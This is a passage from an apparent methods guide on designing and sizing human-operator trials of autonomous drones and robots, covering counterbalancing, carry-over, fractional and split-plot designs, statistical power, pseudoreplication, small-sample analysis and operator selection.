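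### Learning, carry-over and the order of runs

Within-operator designs have their own problem because practice and tiredness build up from run to run, as they would for the sergeants who all fly one drone in the morning and two in the afternoon.

Counterbalancing deals with this by giving operators different orders, so that each condition comes early as often as late. Six conditions have 720 possible orders, but six well-chosen ones are enough. In the table below, A and B are manual, C and D are approval, and E and F are veto, with the slow tempo first in each pair.

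| Order | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Run 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | F | C | E | D |
| 2 | B | C | A | D | F | E |
| 3 | C | D | B | E | A | F |
| 4 | D | E | C | F | B | A |
| 5 | E | F | D | A | C | B |
| 6 | F | A | E | B | D | C |

Every condition appears once in every position and comes immediately after each of the others exactly once. The balance holds only if the same number of operators follows each order, so each reliability group needs a multiple of 6 operators. The smallest balanced trial has 12 operators in all, which is usually too few to detect an interaction. If an operator drops out, the replacement should get the same order.

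An operator cannot search the same road six times, because he will remember where the trucks were, so the team needs six roads of similar difficulty. If the veto condition always used the same road and that road was easy, the veto rule would appear better than it is. Teams usually fix the sequence of roads and rotate the conditions across them.

Carry-over is harder to remove. It happens when one condition changes how people behave in the next, and counterbalancing cancels it only if the effect is the same in both directions. Suppose operators find 10 points more trucks with veto than with manual. Those who start with veto learn from the software what a hidden truck looks like and gain 10 points when they move to manual, so they show no advantage for veto. Those who start with manual gain only 2 points from practice before veto, so they show a 12-point advantage. The average across the two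 orders is 6 points, although the true advantage is 10.

The effect of the number of vehicles can also carry over from one condition to the next. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* tests the hypothesis that workload stays high after some robots leave a swarm, a large group of robots that people supervise together. If the hypothesis is right, an operator who flies two drones and then one will overrate the workload of flying one, so the second drone will seem to add less workload than it does.

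A team can look for carry-over by comparing only each operator's first run, since nothing came before it. This leaves out most of the data, so it works better as a check than as the main analysis. A practice run and a rest before each change of rules also help reduce carry-over. If the team expects strong carry-over, the factor should vary between operators. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested three displays for a ground robot with 45 students in three separate groups. The first display showed the robot's current status, the second added its reasoning, and the third also added its projected future. A student who had already seen the robot's reasoning would probably have remembered it when using the plainer display. The groups did not differ significantly on situation awareness, but with so few people per display, the study could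 easily have missed a modest difference.

### A best level that differed between people

Level of autonomy can also interact with a characteristic of the operator. In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013) tested RoboLeader, the route-planning software agent, on 30 paid volunteers from the Orlando area. Each commanded a simulated convoy of a drone, a ground robot and a crewed vehicle, and watched the camera views around the crewed vehicle for armed people.

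In the manual condition, the participant kept the vehicles the right distance apart and changed the route when a report or an obstacle required it. In the semi-autonomous condition, RoboLeader kept the spacing. In the condition the researchers called fully autonomous, RoboLeader kept the spacing and also proposed new routes, which the participant could accept or reject. Requiring the participant's approval for a new route is only level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the same as the approval rule in the road search.

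Each participant completed three missions, one at each level of autonomy. The missions came in the same order for everyone, and the researchers assigned levels to missions using a Latin square, a grid in which each condition appears once in every row and column.

| | Manual | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed people and vehicles detected | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| False alarms per mission | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
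| Situation awareness questions correct | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Workload score | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |

Automating the spacing raised detection by almost 11 points. Adding the route proposals lowered participants' perceived workload but did not help them find more threats. The differences in situation awareness were not significant.

Wright and colleagues then split the participants in half by their scores on a spatial orientation test. The low scorers detected more threats with each step up in autonomy. The high scorers did best in the semi-autonomous condition and fell to the low scorers' level in the fully autonomous one. The researchers suggest that too much automation may leave skilled operators disengaged.

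This evidence is too thin to justify giving different soldiers different software settings. The interaction had a p-value of about 0.03, with 15 people in each half. The researchers examined four personal scores, two for spatial ability and one each for attention and gaming, and the other spatial test showed no sign of the same pattern (p = 0.88). They also write in their abstract that people with high attentional control benefited from more autonomy while those with low control did not, but their test of that interaction on workload gave a p-value of 0.86. Researchers also cannot assign spatial ability at random, so the high scorers may have differed from the low scorers in other ways that matter, such as experience or motivation.

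Chen and colleagues offer some support. In their study, participants with high attentional control spotted more threats along the route when they drove the robot themselves, while those with low control spotted more when it drove itself (p well below 0.01). Both studies therefore suggest that more capable people gain less from automation, although they measured different abilities. A trial to settle the question would choose one ability test in advance and recruit enough people with high and low scores.

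The RoboLeader design also left out one of its four possible conditions. Help with spacing and help with routes could each be on or off, but the researchers did not test route proposals with manual spacing. The results therefore don't establish whether route proposals are unhelpful in general or only when spacing is already automatic. Threat density was the same in every mission, so the best level of autonomy might be different in a town with more threats.

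### Crews instead of single operators

Most safety regulators allow a crew to fly only one remotely piloted aircraft at a time, according to *A Multi-Method Approach To Work Design for Crew* (Marshall, Sanderson and Neal, 2023). Better automation should let crews fly several, which would raise questions such as how many people should share the work and how they should divide it.

*Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) reports a desktop simulation of this problem, in which the number of aircraft, starting from two, set the task load. The researchers wanted to know how much harder the job gets when several operators have to coordinate several aircraft. Coordination is a good reason to vary these factors together. A second person can take over half the aircraft, but the two then have to talk, agree and hand things over. This extra work might outweigh the help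 with two aircraft but not with six, which would be an interaction between crew size and task load.

Experiments with crews raise two design problems that experiments with single operators avoid. First, some combinations of crew size and division of work do not exist, because a crew of one has nobody to divide the work with. Researchers can vary the division of work only within the larger crews and compare the single operator with them separately. Second, each crew, rather than each person, produces a score. Twenty-four people therefore provide 24 data points in a trial of single operators but only 12 in a trial of pairs, and two people in the same crew share each other's mistakes.

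A job can be divided in many ways, so there can be too many conditions to test. Marshall and colleagues use experiments with people alongside cognitive work analysis, which maps what the job demands, and computer models of the crew. A team can run hundreds of arrangements through a model overnight, drop the unpromising ones, and test the few that remain with crews. But if the model is wrong about people, the team may discard a good arrangement without testing it on them.

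### Factors that are slow to change

An experimenter can change every factor between simulator runs with a few clicks, but in the field some factors take hours to change. Loading a different software build onto the drones may require a technician and a test flight, and night runs have to wait until dark. If the software changes in a fully random order, the team could spend most of its range time reloading it.

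A split-plot design keeps the slow factor fixed for a block of runs and varies the others within the block. The name comes from farming trials, where researchers treated a whole field one way, such as by irrigating it, and tested several kinds of seed in strips inside it. For the road search, each block could be a day, with the 90% software used on four days and the 60% software on four others. A new operator each day would do all three levels of autonomy at both tempos, making 6 runs a day and 48 in total.

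The analysis has to treat each day as a block, because wind, light, the operator and anything else that differs between days affects all six runs in a day. The software comparison is therefore based on 8 days, while the autonomy comparison uses all 48 runs because each day includes every level.

Suppose, for illustration, that detection scores have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 6 points from day to day and 8 points from run to run within a day. The estimate of the software effect will then typically be off by about 4.8 points. An analyst who treats the 48 runs as independent will report an error of about 2.9 points, and may well mistake the effect of a run of windy days for a software effect. The comparison of veto with approval, in which differences between days cancel, has an error of about 2.8 points.

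The structure is the same as when reliability was a between-operator factor in the simulator, with days in place of people. To learn more about the slow factor, a team has to add days, since extra runs within a day help very little. It should also mix the order of the days. If the 90% software flies all of the first week and the 60% software all of the second, a change in the weather will look like an effect of the software. Field trials rarely go to plan, and lost runs make this design harder to analyse.

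### Running half of the conditions

Even a modest design can take too long. Four factors with two settings each make 16 conditions, which take 5 hours and 20 minutes at 20 minutes per run. A fractional design runs a carefully chosen subset of the conditions. The half fraction below has 8 runs and takes 2 hours and 40 minutes.

| Run | Rule | Tempo | Software right | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
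| 1 | Approval | Slow | 90% | One |
| 2 | Veto | Slow | 90% | Two |
| 3 | Approval | Fast | 90% | Two |
| 4 | Veto | Fast | 90% | One |
| 5 | Approval | Slow | 60% | Two |
| 6 | Veto | Slow | 60% | One |
| 7 | Approval | Fast | 60% | One |
| 8 | Veto | Fast | 60% | Two |

To build the design, the team lists all eight combinations of the first three factors and then sets the number of drones for each. Approval, slow, 90% and one drone are the "low" settings. A run gets two drones if an odd number of its first three factors are at their high settings, and one drone otherwise. Each setting of each factor appears in four runs, and each pair of settings from different factors appears together in two, so the main effects are not mixed up with one another.

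With only eight runs, some interactions cannot be separated from each other. To estimate the interaction between rule and tempo, the analyst compares runs 1, 4, 5 and 8, where the two are both low or both high, with the other four. Reliability and the number of drones are also both low or both high in runs 1, 4, 5 and 8, but not in any of the other four. The interaction between reliability and drones is therefore estimated from the same comparison, and no analysis of these eight runs can tell the two interactions apart.

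The full list of effects that become indistinguishable is:

| This effect | Cannot be told apart from |
|---|---|
| Rule × tempo | Reliability × drones |
| Rule × reliability | Tempo × drones |
| Rule × drones | Tempo × reliability |
| Each main effect | The interaction of the other three factors |

Statisticians usually accept the last row, because interactions among three factors tend to be small. The other rows are a serious problem for trials of autonomy. Ruff and Calhoun's summary of the Air Force simulations described an interaction between the level of autonomy and the reliability of a route planner. In this half fraction, the same pattern could arise because a second drone is especially hard to handle at a fast tempo, which is quite plausible. The first explanation would give a force reason to choose its rule according to the quality of its software, but the second would have no bearing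 on the rule.

A half fraction is therefore better for an early trial, when a team has a long list of factors and wants to know which ones matter. It is a poor choice when the decision depends on an interaction. If the results are ambiguous, the team can run the other eight conditions later to separate the paired effects.

With enough operators, a better option is for half of them to do the eight runs above and the other half to do the remaining eight. Each operator's session still lasts 2 hours and 40 minutes, but the trial covers all 16 conditions, and the analyst can combine the groups to separate all the interactions between pairs of factors. Only the interaction of all four factors can't be separated from the difference between the two groups of operators, and few people would base a decision on that interaction.

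### Designed tests and free play

In October 2010, J. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, issued guidance on using designed experiments in operational tests. He wanted test plans to state the goal, the quantities to measure, the factors likely to affect them and how to vary those factors.

His reasons included coverage and cost. A system has to work in many combinations of terrain, light, enemy and mission, and a plan that varies these on purpose is less likely to miss important conditions than one that tests whatever conditions happen to occur. When a programme office asks why it must pay for 40 missions instead of 20, both sides can use the plan's statistical power to weigh the cost of more runs against the extra confidence. In 2013 his office added guidance on how to judge whether a design is statistically adequate.

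Some testers prefer free play, in which a unit gets a mission and an opposing force and both sides fight as they see fit. They object that an enemy who follows a test matrix is unrealistic, because a real opponent would notice that the drones circle before reporting and start to put out decoys. They also point out that a unit in a large test may complete only a dozen or so missions, barely enough to fill each cell of a design once. And a matrix varies only the factors that somebody thought to list, whereas free play can turn up unexpected problems.

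The team can run a factorial design on the road search without scripting every move. It needs to set the autonomy rule, the software build and perhaps the time of day before each mission, and assign them at random. The convoy and the opposing force can then act freely while the team records how many shapes appeared and how busy the operator was. The results are noisier than a simulator's, and the team measures tempo instead of setting it.

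Free play causes more trouble when operators can also choose the level of autonomy, as the sergeants could choose their number of drones. Crews would probably use veto mainly when little was happening, which would make its results look better than they should. Running more missions would make those results look more certain without correcting the bias.

The objection about unexpected problems is the hardest to answer with a design. No one would include decoys in the design matrix until an opposing force had tried them. A test team can reserve a few missions after the randomized runs for crews to choose their own settings while the opposing force tries to break the system. Those missions should stay out of the comparison between rules, but anything important they reveal can become a factor in the next trial.

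## How many operators a trial needs

Operators differ from one another, and each is quicker on some runs than on others, so even two equally good conditions would almost never produce exactly equal averages. A trial with too few operators can miss a real difference, or show a large one only because of who happened to take part.

### Statistical power

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. "Detects" usually means that the result is statistically significant, so a difference at least this large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the conditions were really equal. Most researchers aim for 80% power. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022), in *Have I Got the Power?*, trace the pairing of 5% and 80% to Jacob Cohen, who thought it a good balance between a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm and a one-in-five risk of missing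 a real effect.

Suppose the veto rule cuts the average time to report a truck by 5 seconds. Each operator works under both rules, and the team subtracts one time from the other. Some operators are 15 seconds faster under the veto rule and others are 5 seconds slower, so these differences have a standard deviation of 10 seconds. The true effect is then half a standard deviation, which researchers conventionally call medium.

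With 34 operators, the measured average difference is typically off by 10/√34, or about 1.7 seconds. The measured difference must exceed about 3.5 seconds to be significant, and since the true difference is 5 seconds, about 80% of such trials would reach that threshold. With 12 operators, the typical error is 2.9 seconds and the threshold rises to about 6.4 seconds, which is more than the true difference, so only about one trial in three would reach it.

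Trials that reached significance would also overstate the saving. A 12-operator trial reaches significance only if chance has pushed its estimate above the true saving of 5 seconds, so a commander who hears only about significant results will expect to save 7 or 8 seconds. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara, in *Crisis Ahead?* (2022), list this inflation among the reasons why so many published findings in psychology have failed to replicate.

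For other effects, if d is the effect in standard deviations, a trial in which every operator sees both conditions needs about 7.85/d² + 2 operators. A trial with separate groups needs about 15.7/d² + 1 operators in each group. For d = 0.5, the first design needs 34 operators and the second needs 64 per group, or 128 in total. Raising the power to 90% increases the totals to 44 and 172. A force that worries more about overlooking a dangerous rule than about rejecting a good one has reason to choose the higher power.

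Halving the effect a trial must detect roughly quadruples the number of operators it needs. The sample size therefore depends heavily on the smallest difference the commander would act on, which the staff set before the trial. Detecting a 5-second saving takes about four times as many operators as detecting a 10-second one.

### What the half is half of

The figures 34 and 128 use different standard deviations. In the paired trial, an effect of 0.5 means half the standard deviation of the differences between each operator's two scores. With separate groups, it means half the standard deviation of the operators' scores. The two standard deviations are equal only if the correlation between an operator's scores under the two rules is 0.5. Bartlett and colleagues assume this correlation without saying so when they compare a design with separate groups (152 people for an effect of 0.46) with a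 within-operator one (40 people).

If the effect is half a standard deviation of the scores, the paired trial needs these numbers:

| Correlation between an operator's two scores | Operators needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 15 |

A high correlation means that operators who are quick under approval also tend to be quick under veto, so subtracting each operator's time in one condition from their time in the other removes most of the variation between people. A pilot run gives a rough estimate of the correlation, and a cautious team plans for a lower value than the estimate.

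The number of operators is often fixed before planning starts, for example because the unit can spare only twelve people for a week. The team can then calculate instead how small an effect those twelve could detect. The table gives the smallest effect that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting, in standard deviations of the differences (middle column) and of the scores (right-hand column).

| Operators in all | Everyone sees both conditions | Two separate groups |
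|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 24 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 34 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 128 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The Air Force test of whether the timing of adaptive automation matters put 24 participants in two groups, so it had little chance of finding an effect smaller than 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. *Bloom* (2025), a study of language-model software for changing people's behaviour, reports the smallest effects it could detect. With 54 participants, it could detect changes within a person of 0.39 standard deviations or more, but differences between groups only from 0.78. The measured changes within people were between 0.59 and 0.75, and the group differences were between −0.22 and 0.23. The researchers concluded that the study had too little power for the group comparison, which is a better reading than "no difference".

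### Where the expected effect comes from

Choosing the effect size is the hardest step, and Bartlett and colleagues criticize each of the usual shortcuts. Averaging earlier studies tends to give too large an estimate, because journals prefer significant results. A small pilot gives an unreliable estimate. If the pilot shows a big effect, the team plans too small a trial, and if it shows none, the team may drop a good idea. Cohen's labels of small, medium and large don't match across different measures of effect size.

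*Vid2Real HRI* (2024) showed people videos of a robot asking for help and used their ratings to plan a study with real encounters. The ratings implied that 22 people would give 95% power to compare a plain robot with one that also gestured and spoke. But people who say they would help a robot may not stop on their way to work to do it, so the real effect could be much smaller and 22 people too few.

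The other approach is to simulate the participants with a language model. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compares the effects found in simulated and real people across several psychology experiments. Excluding one experiment with almost no real effect, the effects in the best-informed simulations implied a need for 3 to 20 participants per condition, while the real effects required 21 to 145. A force that planned a trial this way would probably recruit far too few operators.

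The team can avoid these problems by basing the sample size on the smallest difference that would change the commander's decision, because then it doesn't have to predict the true effect. If the true effect is smaller than this difference, missing it does little harm. The team still needs to estimate how much operators differ from one another, and a pilot can estimate that better than it can estimate the effect.

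For designs with many runs per operator, simple sample-size formulas may not fit, and the team can simulate the whole trial instead. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted a statistical model to a pilot with 57 people. The study kept the model's estimates of how people and tasks vary but replaced the pilot's effects with the effects it aimed to detect. It then simulated trials with 100 to 500 people and counted how often the analysis found those effects. With 300 people, it found them more than 80% of the time.

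A sample-size calculation gives the number of operators whose data must be usable. In the second study of *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), the researchers had to exclude 209 of 551 online participants. Most of those who failed the attention checks were working without help from the software, so the losses were uneven across the conditions. Soldiers in a supervised trial will probably pay more attention, but they get called away, fall ill or lose a run to a radio fault. A team that needs 34 operators should book about 40, but if one condition loses more people than another, a larger sample won't fix the comparison.

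### Why more runs do not replace more people

Simulator time is often easier to get than operators, so it is tempting to test a few people many times. This helps only up to a point. Two kinds of variation blur the comparison of the two rules:

- Operators respond differently to the change of rule. One gains 12 seconds from the veto and another loses 2. This is the operator-by-condition variance.
- The same operator under the same rule takes longer on some runs than on others. This is the run variance.

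Averaging many runs per operator removes the second kind but not the first, because however well the team knows what twelve people gain, it has still tested only twelve people. The variance of the estimated difference is:

(operator-by-condition variance + 2 × run variance / runs per condition) / operators

The factor of 2 appears because the difference is between two averages, one for each rule. Adding runs shrinks only the run variance term, while adding operators shrinks the whole expression.

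Suppose the operators' true gains have a standard deviation of 6 seconds, and runs by the same operator have a standard deviation of 20 seconds. With 10 runs in each of the two conditions, the variance of one operator's measured gain is 6² + 2 × 20²/10 = 116. Dividing by 12 operators gives 9.7, the variance of the average gain. Its square root, 3.1 seconds, is the standard error, or the typical error of the estimate.

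| Operators | Runs per condition, each operator | Runs in all | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 240 | 3.1 s | ± 6.8 s |
| 12 | 100 | 2,400 | 1.9 s | ± 4.2 s |
| 24 | 10 | 480 | 2.2 s | ± 4.5 s |
| 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 4.2 s | ± 54 s |

Doubling the operators from 12 to 24 gives nearly the same precision as increasing the runs per condition from 10 to 100. With two conditions and 20 minutes per run, each operator would spend 67 hours in the simulator at 100 runs per condition, but less than seven at 10. With 12 operators, the standard error cannot fall below 1.7 seconds, however many runs each completes.

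A trial with few operators also gives a poor estimate of how much operators vary, especially with only two. To allow for this, the interval for two operators is calculated by multiplying the standard error by 12.7, instead of about 2 for a large sample, which is why it is so wide. Some trials have been this small, including a live swarm trial with two commanders and a vehicle trial with two soldiers.

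### Counting runs as if they were people

Pseudoreplication is counting many readings from a few people as if they came from many people. If two operators each completed 100 runs per condition, an analyst could treat the data as 200 independent readings per condition. The standard error would appear to be 2 seconds and the confidence interval about ± 4 seconds, when the correct interval is about ± 60 seconds.

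Suppose the two rules are equally good on average, with the same spreads as before. An analyst who treats runs as independent will report a significant difference about 10% of the time with 10 runs per condition, and about 40% of the time with 100. Extra runs raise this false-positive rate because they shrink the apparent uncertainty but not the differences between operators. Extra operators don't lower it, because the true and apparent uncertainty shrink together.

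A simple way to avoid counting runs instead of operators is to average each operator's results in each condition, take the difference between the two averages, and analyse those differences. Twelve operators then give twelve numbers. If everyone completes the same number of runs, this gives the same answer as more complicated methods. A reader can often spot the mistake from the degrees of freedom, a figure in the test result that grows with the number of independent readings. A paired comparison of 12 operators should have 11 degrees of freedom, so a figure above 200 almost certainly means that runs were counted instead.

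### Interactions need more people

Suppose a team wants to know whether the veto rule helps more on busy roads than on quiet ones. In a two-by-two design with separate groups, a quarter of the operators work in each combination of rule and tempo. The main effect of the rule is estimated by comparing half the operators with the other half. The interaction is the rule's effect on busy roads minus its effect on quiet roads. Each of those two effects is estimated from half the operators, so its variance is double that of the main effect, and subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again. The standard error is therefore twice as large, and detecting an interaction of the same size as the main effect takes about four times as many operators. For an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, that means about 500 people instead of 128.

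How much harder the interaction is to detect depends on its shape:

| Effect of the veto rule on busy roads | On quiet roads | Main effect | Interaction | People needed for the interaction, compared with the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0 points | 5 | 10 | The same |
| 10 points | 5 points | 7.5 | 5 | 9 times as many |
| 10 points | 10 points less | 0 | 20 | No main effect to detect |

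Reversals, where a rule helps in some conditions and hurts in others, matter most to a commander and are the easiest interactions to detect. If a rule helps everywhere but somewhat more on busy roads, detecting that difference could take thousands of people, and the commander would probably choose the same rule either way.

Bartlett and colleagues' worked example of a two-by-two design with separate groups needs only 125 people, rather than 500, because it assumes an interaction twice as large as the one above. They set the effect at f = 0.253, a "medium" value on another common scale. For a main effect, this is a difference of half a standard deviation, but for an interaction, it means that the effect of one factor changes by a full standard deviation between the settings of the other.

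The penalty also applies if every operator works in all four combinations, since the noise from run to run is still twice as large for the interaction as for the main effect. But the total is much smaller because differences between people cancel. Studies that look for small interactions need very large samples. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, the researchers wanted to detect a small three-way interaction between the type of AI support, the correct answer and whether the model was right. In their simulations, reaching 82% power took 340 participants, 85 for each type of support.

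### Surprise failures

Some of the most important questions concern events that can surprise an operator only once. Suppose the team wants to know whether an operator notices when the truck detector, after working well for two hours, silently stops marking anything on one stretch of road. After the first failure the operator expects another, so his later responses show how a warned operator behaves. Each person therefore gives only one observation, however long the trial lasts.

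If all 12 operators in a trial notice the failure, the trial still cannot rule out a miss rate of up to 22% at the usual 95% confidence. If 22% of all operators would miss the failure, a sample of 12 would contain no misses about one time in twenty, because 0.78 to the power of 12 is about 0.05. If one of the 12 misses it, the upper limit rises to 34%.

| Operators, none of whom misses the failure | Highest miss rate still consistent with the result |
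|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If 30 or more operators are tested and none misses an error, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of operators. This approximation doesn't apply to repeated runs by the same people. Twelve operators who each catch 50 routine errors by the software have caught 600 in all, but this doesn't show that the miss rate for an unexpected error is below 0.5%.

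Comparing two rules on a surprise also requires separate groups, since nobody can be surprised twice in the same way. To have an 80% chance of telling a 10% miss rate under approval from a 30% rate under veto, a team needs about 62 operators per group. Few forces will pay for a trial that size with qualified crews. A team can more realistically use a single surprise, at the end of each operator's last run, to find out whether misses are common. If five of twelve operators miss the failure, the rule or the display has a serious problem, and the team can act on it without a precise rate.

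### What researchers actually do

Most studies of people working with robots are much smaller than these figures require. Leichtmann and colleagues looked at nine meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. The median sample size, where reported, was between 21 and 37 people. About three-quarters of the studies of cognitive training with robots had fewer than 20. Most of the effects were small to moderate. A study with 22 people has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.63 standard deviations if everyone sees both conditions, or about 1.3 if they are split into two groups.

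Few researchers explain how they chose their sample sizes. Bartlett and colleagues found 68 papers from two conferences, HRI 2020 and RO-MAN 2019, that reported an experiment with people. Only five mentioned a power analysis, which three had done before collecting data and two afterwards. Power calculated afterwards from the observed effect only restates the p-value, so a non-significant finding always appears to have had low power.

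More recent surveys show little improvement. Moussaoui, Marra-Dotts and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Size Justifications and Open Science Practices in Human Factors (2020–2024)*, examined every article the journal published in those years. Most articles mentioned none of the transparency practices they looked for, such as explaining how the researchers set the sample size. Holthaus, Rossi and colleagues, in *Would Human-Robot Interaction Conferences Benefit From More Formal Reporting?* (2025), note that human-robot interaction research still has no reporting standard. They tested a form, based on a draft IEEE recommended practice, that asks for the number of participants and the reason for it.

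Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020) found in *Recommendations in pre-registrations and internal review board proposals promote formal power analyses* that researchers who were asked for a formal power analysis were more likely to provide one but did not recruit larger samples. Some of them may have chosen an effect size to fit the number of participants they could recruit. A sponsor who reviews a trial plan should therefore check whether it includes a power analysis and ask where the effect size came from.

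A sample-size calculation also applies only to the measure and test the team had in mind. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust*, Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024) varied a robot arm's level of autonomy by changing how much of each movement came from the software rather than the person's hand. Participants followed a moving target with the arm while tapping a rhythm from memory. G*Power, a free program for these calculations, gave a sample of 24 for a medium effect, with four measurements per person. The main analysis compared two settings, high and low autonomy, and with two measurements per person the same inputs give a sample of 34.

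Twenty-four people were plenty for the largest effects. Rated workload and trust both changed by about 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations of the differences. Errors in the shorter taps, used as an objective sign of workload, changed by only about 0.2, which was not significant. Reliably detecting a change that small would take about 170 people. The tapping result is compatible with either no effect or a medium one, so it is weak evidence that autonomy left objective workload unchanged.

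### Working with six to twelve specialists

A force has very few qualified people for some jobs. Bartlett and colleagues accept that a small study can be worth running when a larger one is impossible, as long as the researchers report its power and make claims no stronger than that power supports. They also raise an ethical concern, because participants give their time to a study that may not be able to answer its question.

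The first question is whether the specialists are a sample or the whole population of interest. *Sample Size Justification* (Lakens, 2022) lists six ways to justify a sample size, one of which is to measure the entire population. If a force has nine operators trained on a prototype and tests all nine, it doesn't have to generalise to other people. Differences between operators are then no longer a source of error for a decision about those nine, and many runs per person are a sensible way to increase precision. This justification no longer applies if the force plans to train fifty more operators, because the results would then have to generalise to people who weren't tested.

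If the specialists do stand for a larger group, each should work under every condition. With 12 operators, this cuts the smallest detectable effect from 1.8 standard deviations to 0.9. Choosing people with similar experience can also help. According to *gaining power (1)*, a guide to designing studies, a narrow group of users varies less, which makes an effect easier to detect but limits the conclusion to that group.

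#### Mixed models

A mixed model is a statistical model with separate terms for the average effect of each condition, the differences between operators and the noise between runs. It uses every completed run even when others are missing, which is useful when some operators lose half a day to bad weather. It must include a term that lets the effect of the rule vary from operator to operator. Without that term, the model still treats runs as partly independent, which is a less obvious form of pseudoreplication.

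The method cannot make up for having too few operators. If six operators' gains have an observed standard deviation of 6 seconds, the true standard deviation for operators in general could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 seconds. With so few operators, the software sometimes estimates the variation between them as zero and then gives intervals that are far too narrow. The paired analysis of operator averages is a useful check, and a large disagreement between its results and those of the method is a warning sign.

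#### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, which states what the team believed before the trial and how sure it was. The analysis gives a range of probable values for the effect, so the team can report the probability that the veto rule saves more than 5 seconds. A commander can use that probability more directly than a p-value.

Suppose six operators complete 10 runs per condition and are on average 8 seconds faster with the veto. If the spreads are the same as before and treated as known, the standard error is 4.4 seconds. People with different priors would reach different conclusions from this result.

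| Belief before the trial about the time saved | Estimate after the trial | Chance that the saving exceeds 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| None, give or take 5 s | 4.5 s | 44% |
| None, give or take 20 s | 7.6 s | 73% |
| 10 s, give or take 5 s | 8.9 s | 88% |

A prior with a standard deviation of 5 seconds counts for as much as four or five extra operators, which is a lot in a trial of six. That information needs a source, such as an earlier trial by a different team. The staff should write the prior down before seeing the data and also report the results under a sceptical prior. If the decision depends on which prior they use, as it might here, the trial has not settled it.

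Researchers can also use simulation to check whether a Bayesian trial is large enough. In *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024), the researchers repeatedly simulated data with 25 participants, based on their own estimates, and analysed the results. One comparison met its goal in 41% of the repetitions, while another, in the difficult version of a follow-up experiment, met it in 90.3%. The same number of participants can therefore be enough for one outcome and too few for another. These figures assume that the study's own estimates are correct, so they share some of the weakness of power calculated after the fact.

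#### Sequential stopping

A team can analyse the results at planned points and stop early if the answer is clear. This saves specialists' time, but each analysis needs a stricter threshold. Testing at the ordinary 5% level after each of three batches raises the chance of a false positive to about 11%, and after each of five batches to about 14%. One standard correction for three analyses uses a threshold of p < 0.022 at each one. The corrections assume fairly large batches, so they are approximate with six operators at a time.

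The team should look at the results only after 6, 12 and 18 operators, so that the six-order design for the road search stays balanced. The plan can also include a rule for stopping because the difference is too small to matter. Trials that stop early for success tend to overstate the effect, for the same reason that small trials with significant results do. The team needs no statistical correction if it recruits in batches until a fixed number of people qualify, without looking at the results.

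#### Single-operator designs

A single-operator design tests whether a rule helps a particular operator, which is sometimes more useful to know than whether it helps on average. The operator switches between the rules many times in a random order. Suppose an operator works for eight days, four under each rule. There are 70 ways to choose which four days get the veto. If the choice of rule made no difference to speed, the chance that the four veto days would be the four fastest is 1 in 70, or 1 in 35 if the team would also have counted the four slowest as evidence of an effect.

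The approach then repeats the experiment with other operators. If six out of six are faster with the veto, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about 3% of the time. If five out of six are, chance would produce a result at least that lopsided about 22% of the time. Even six out of six is consistent with a population in which only 61% of operators benefit. Like other within-operator designs, this one works only if carry-over is weak, so it can't compare training courses.

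#### Pooling across trials

If three units can each spare eight specialists, combining their results gives 24 operators. If the effect of the veto is the same in all three units, the pooled standard error is 2.2 seconds, as in a single trial of 24. But the units differ in their instructors, equipment and roads, and the effect may differ too. If it varies between units with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the standard error rises to 3.6 seconds. With only three units from which to estimate that variation, the 95% interval is about ± 16 seconds, compared with about ± 5 if the analyst ignores the variation. Units have the same role here as operators had in the earlier formula, so adding people to the same three units doesn't remove the differences between them.

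Pooling works only if the trials use the same written rules and measure the same outcome, so the teams have to agree on both beforehand. They also have to include every trial, because leaving out the disappointing ones biases the pooled result however many operators it includes. Doane, Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues found in *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors (2020-2024)* that replications are more common in human factors than in some related fields, but that the field could use more by independent teams. Independent teams are especially valuable for autonomy trials because the unit that developed a system often runs its first test.

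## Choosing, recruiting and training the operators

A power calculation gives the number of operators a trial needs, but the results also depend on who the operators are, how they came to take part and how well they know the equipment. Ideally, they would be the people who will operate the system once the force buys it. Those people are often too few or too busy, so the team tests others and can draw fewer of the conclusions it wanted.

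| Operators | What the trial gains | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Large numbers at low cost, with no habits from older equipment | How trained crews would do, or how the task fits with the rest of the job |
| Cadets and officer candidates | Some military knowledge, and a school that can send groups | How experienced sergeants would do |
| Soldiers from ordinary units | A fair picture of the people who would learn a simple new system | How well they would do after months of practice |
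| Qualified specialists | Knowledge of the real job, including what is wrong with the scenario | How the next intake of recruits would do |
| Test pilots | Precise reports of faults, and safe handling of immature equipment | Whether an average crew could cope with those faults |
| Developers | A way to run a fragile prototype at all | Workload, training needs or error rates for anyone else |

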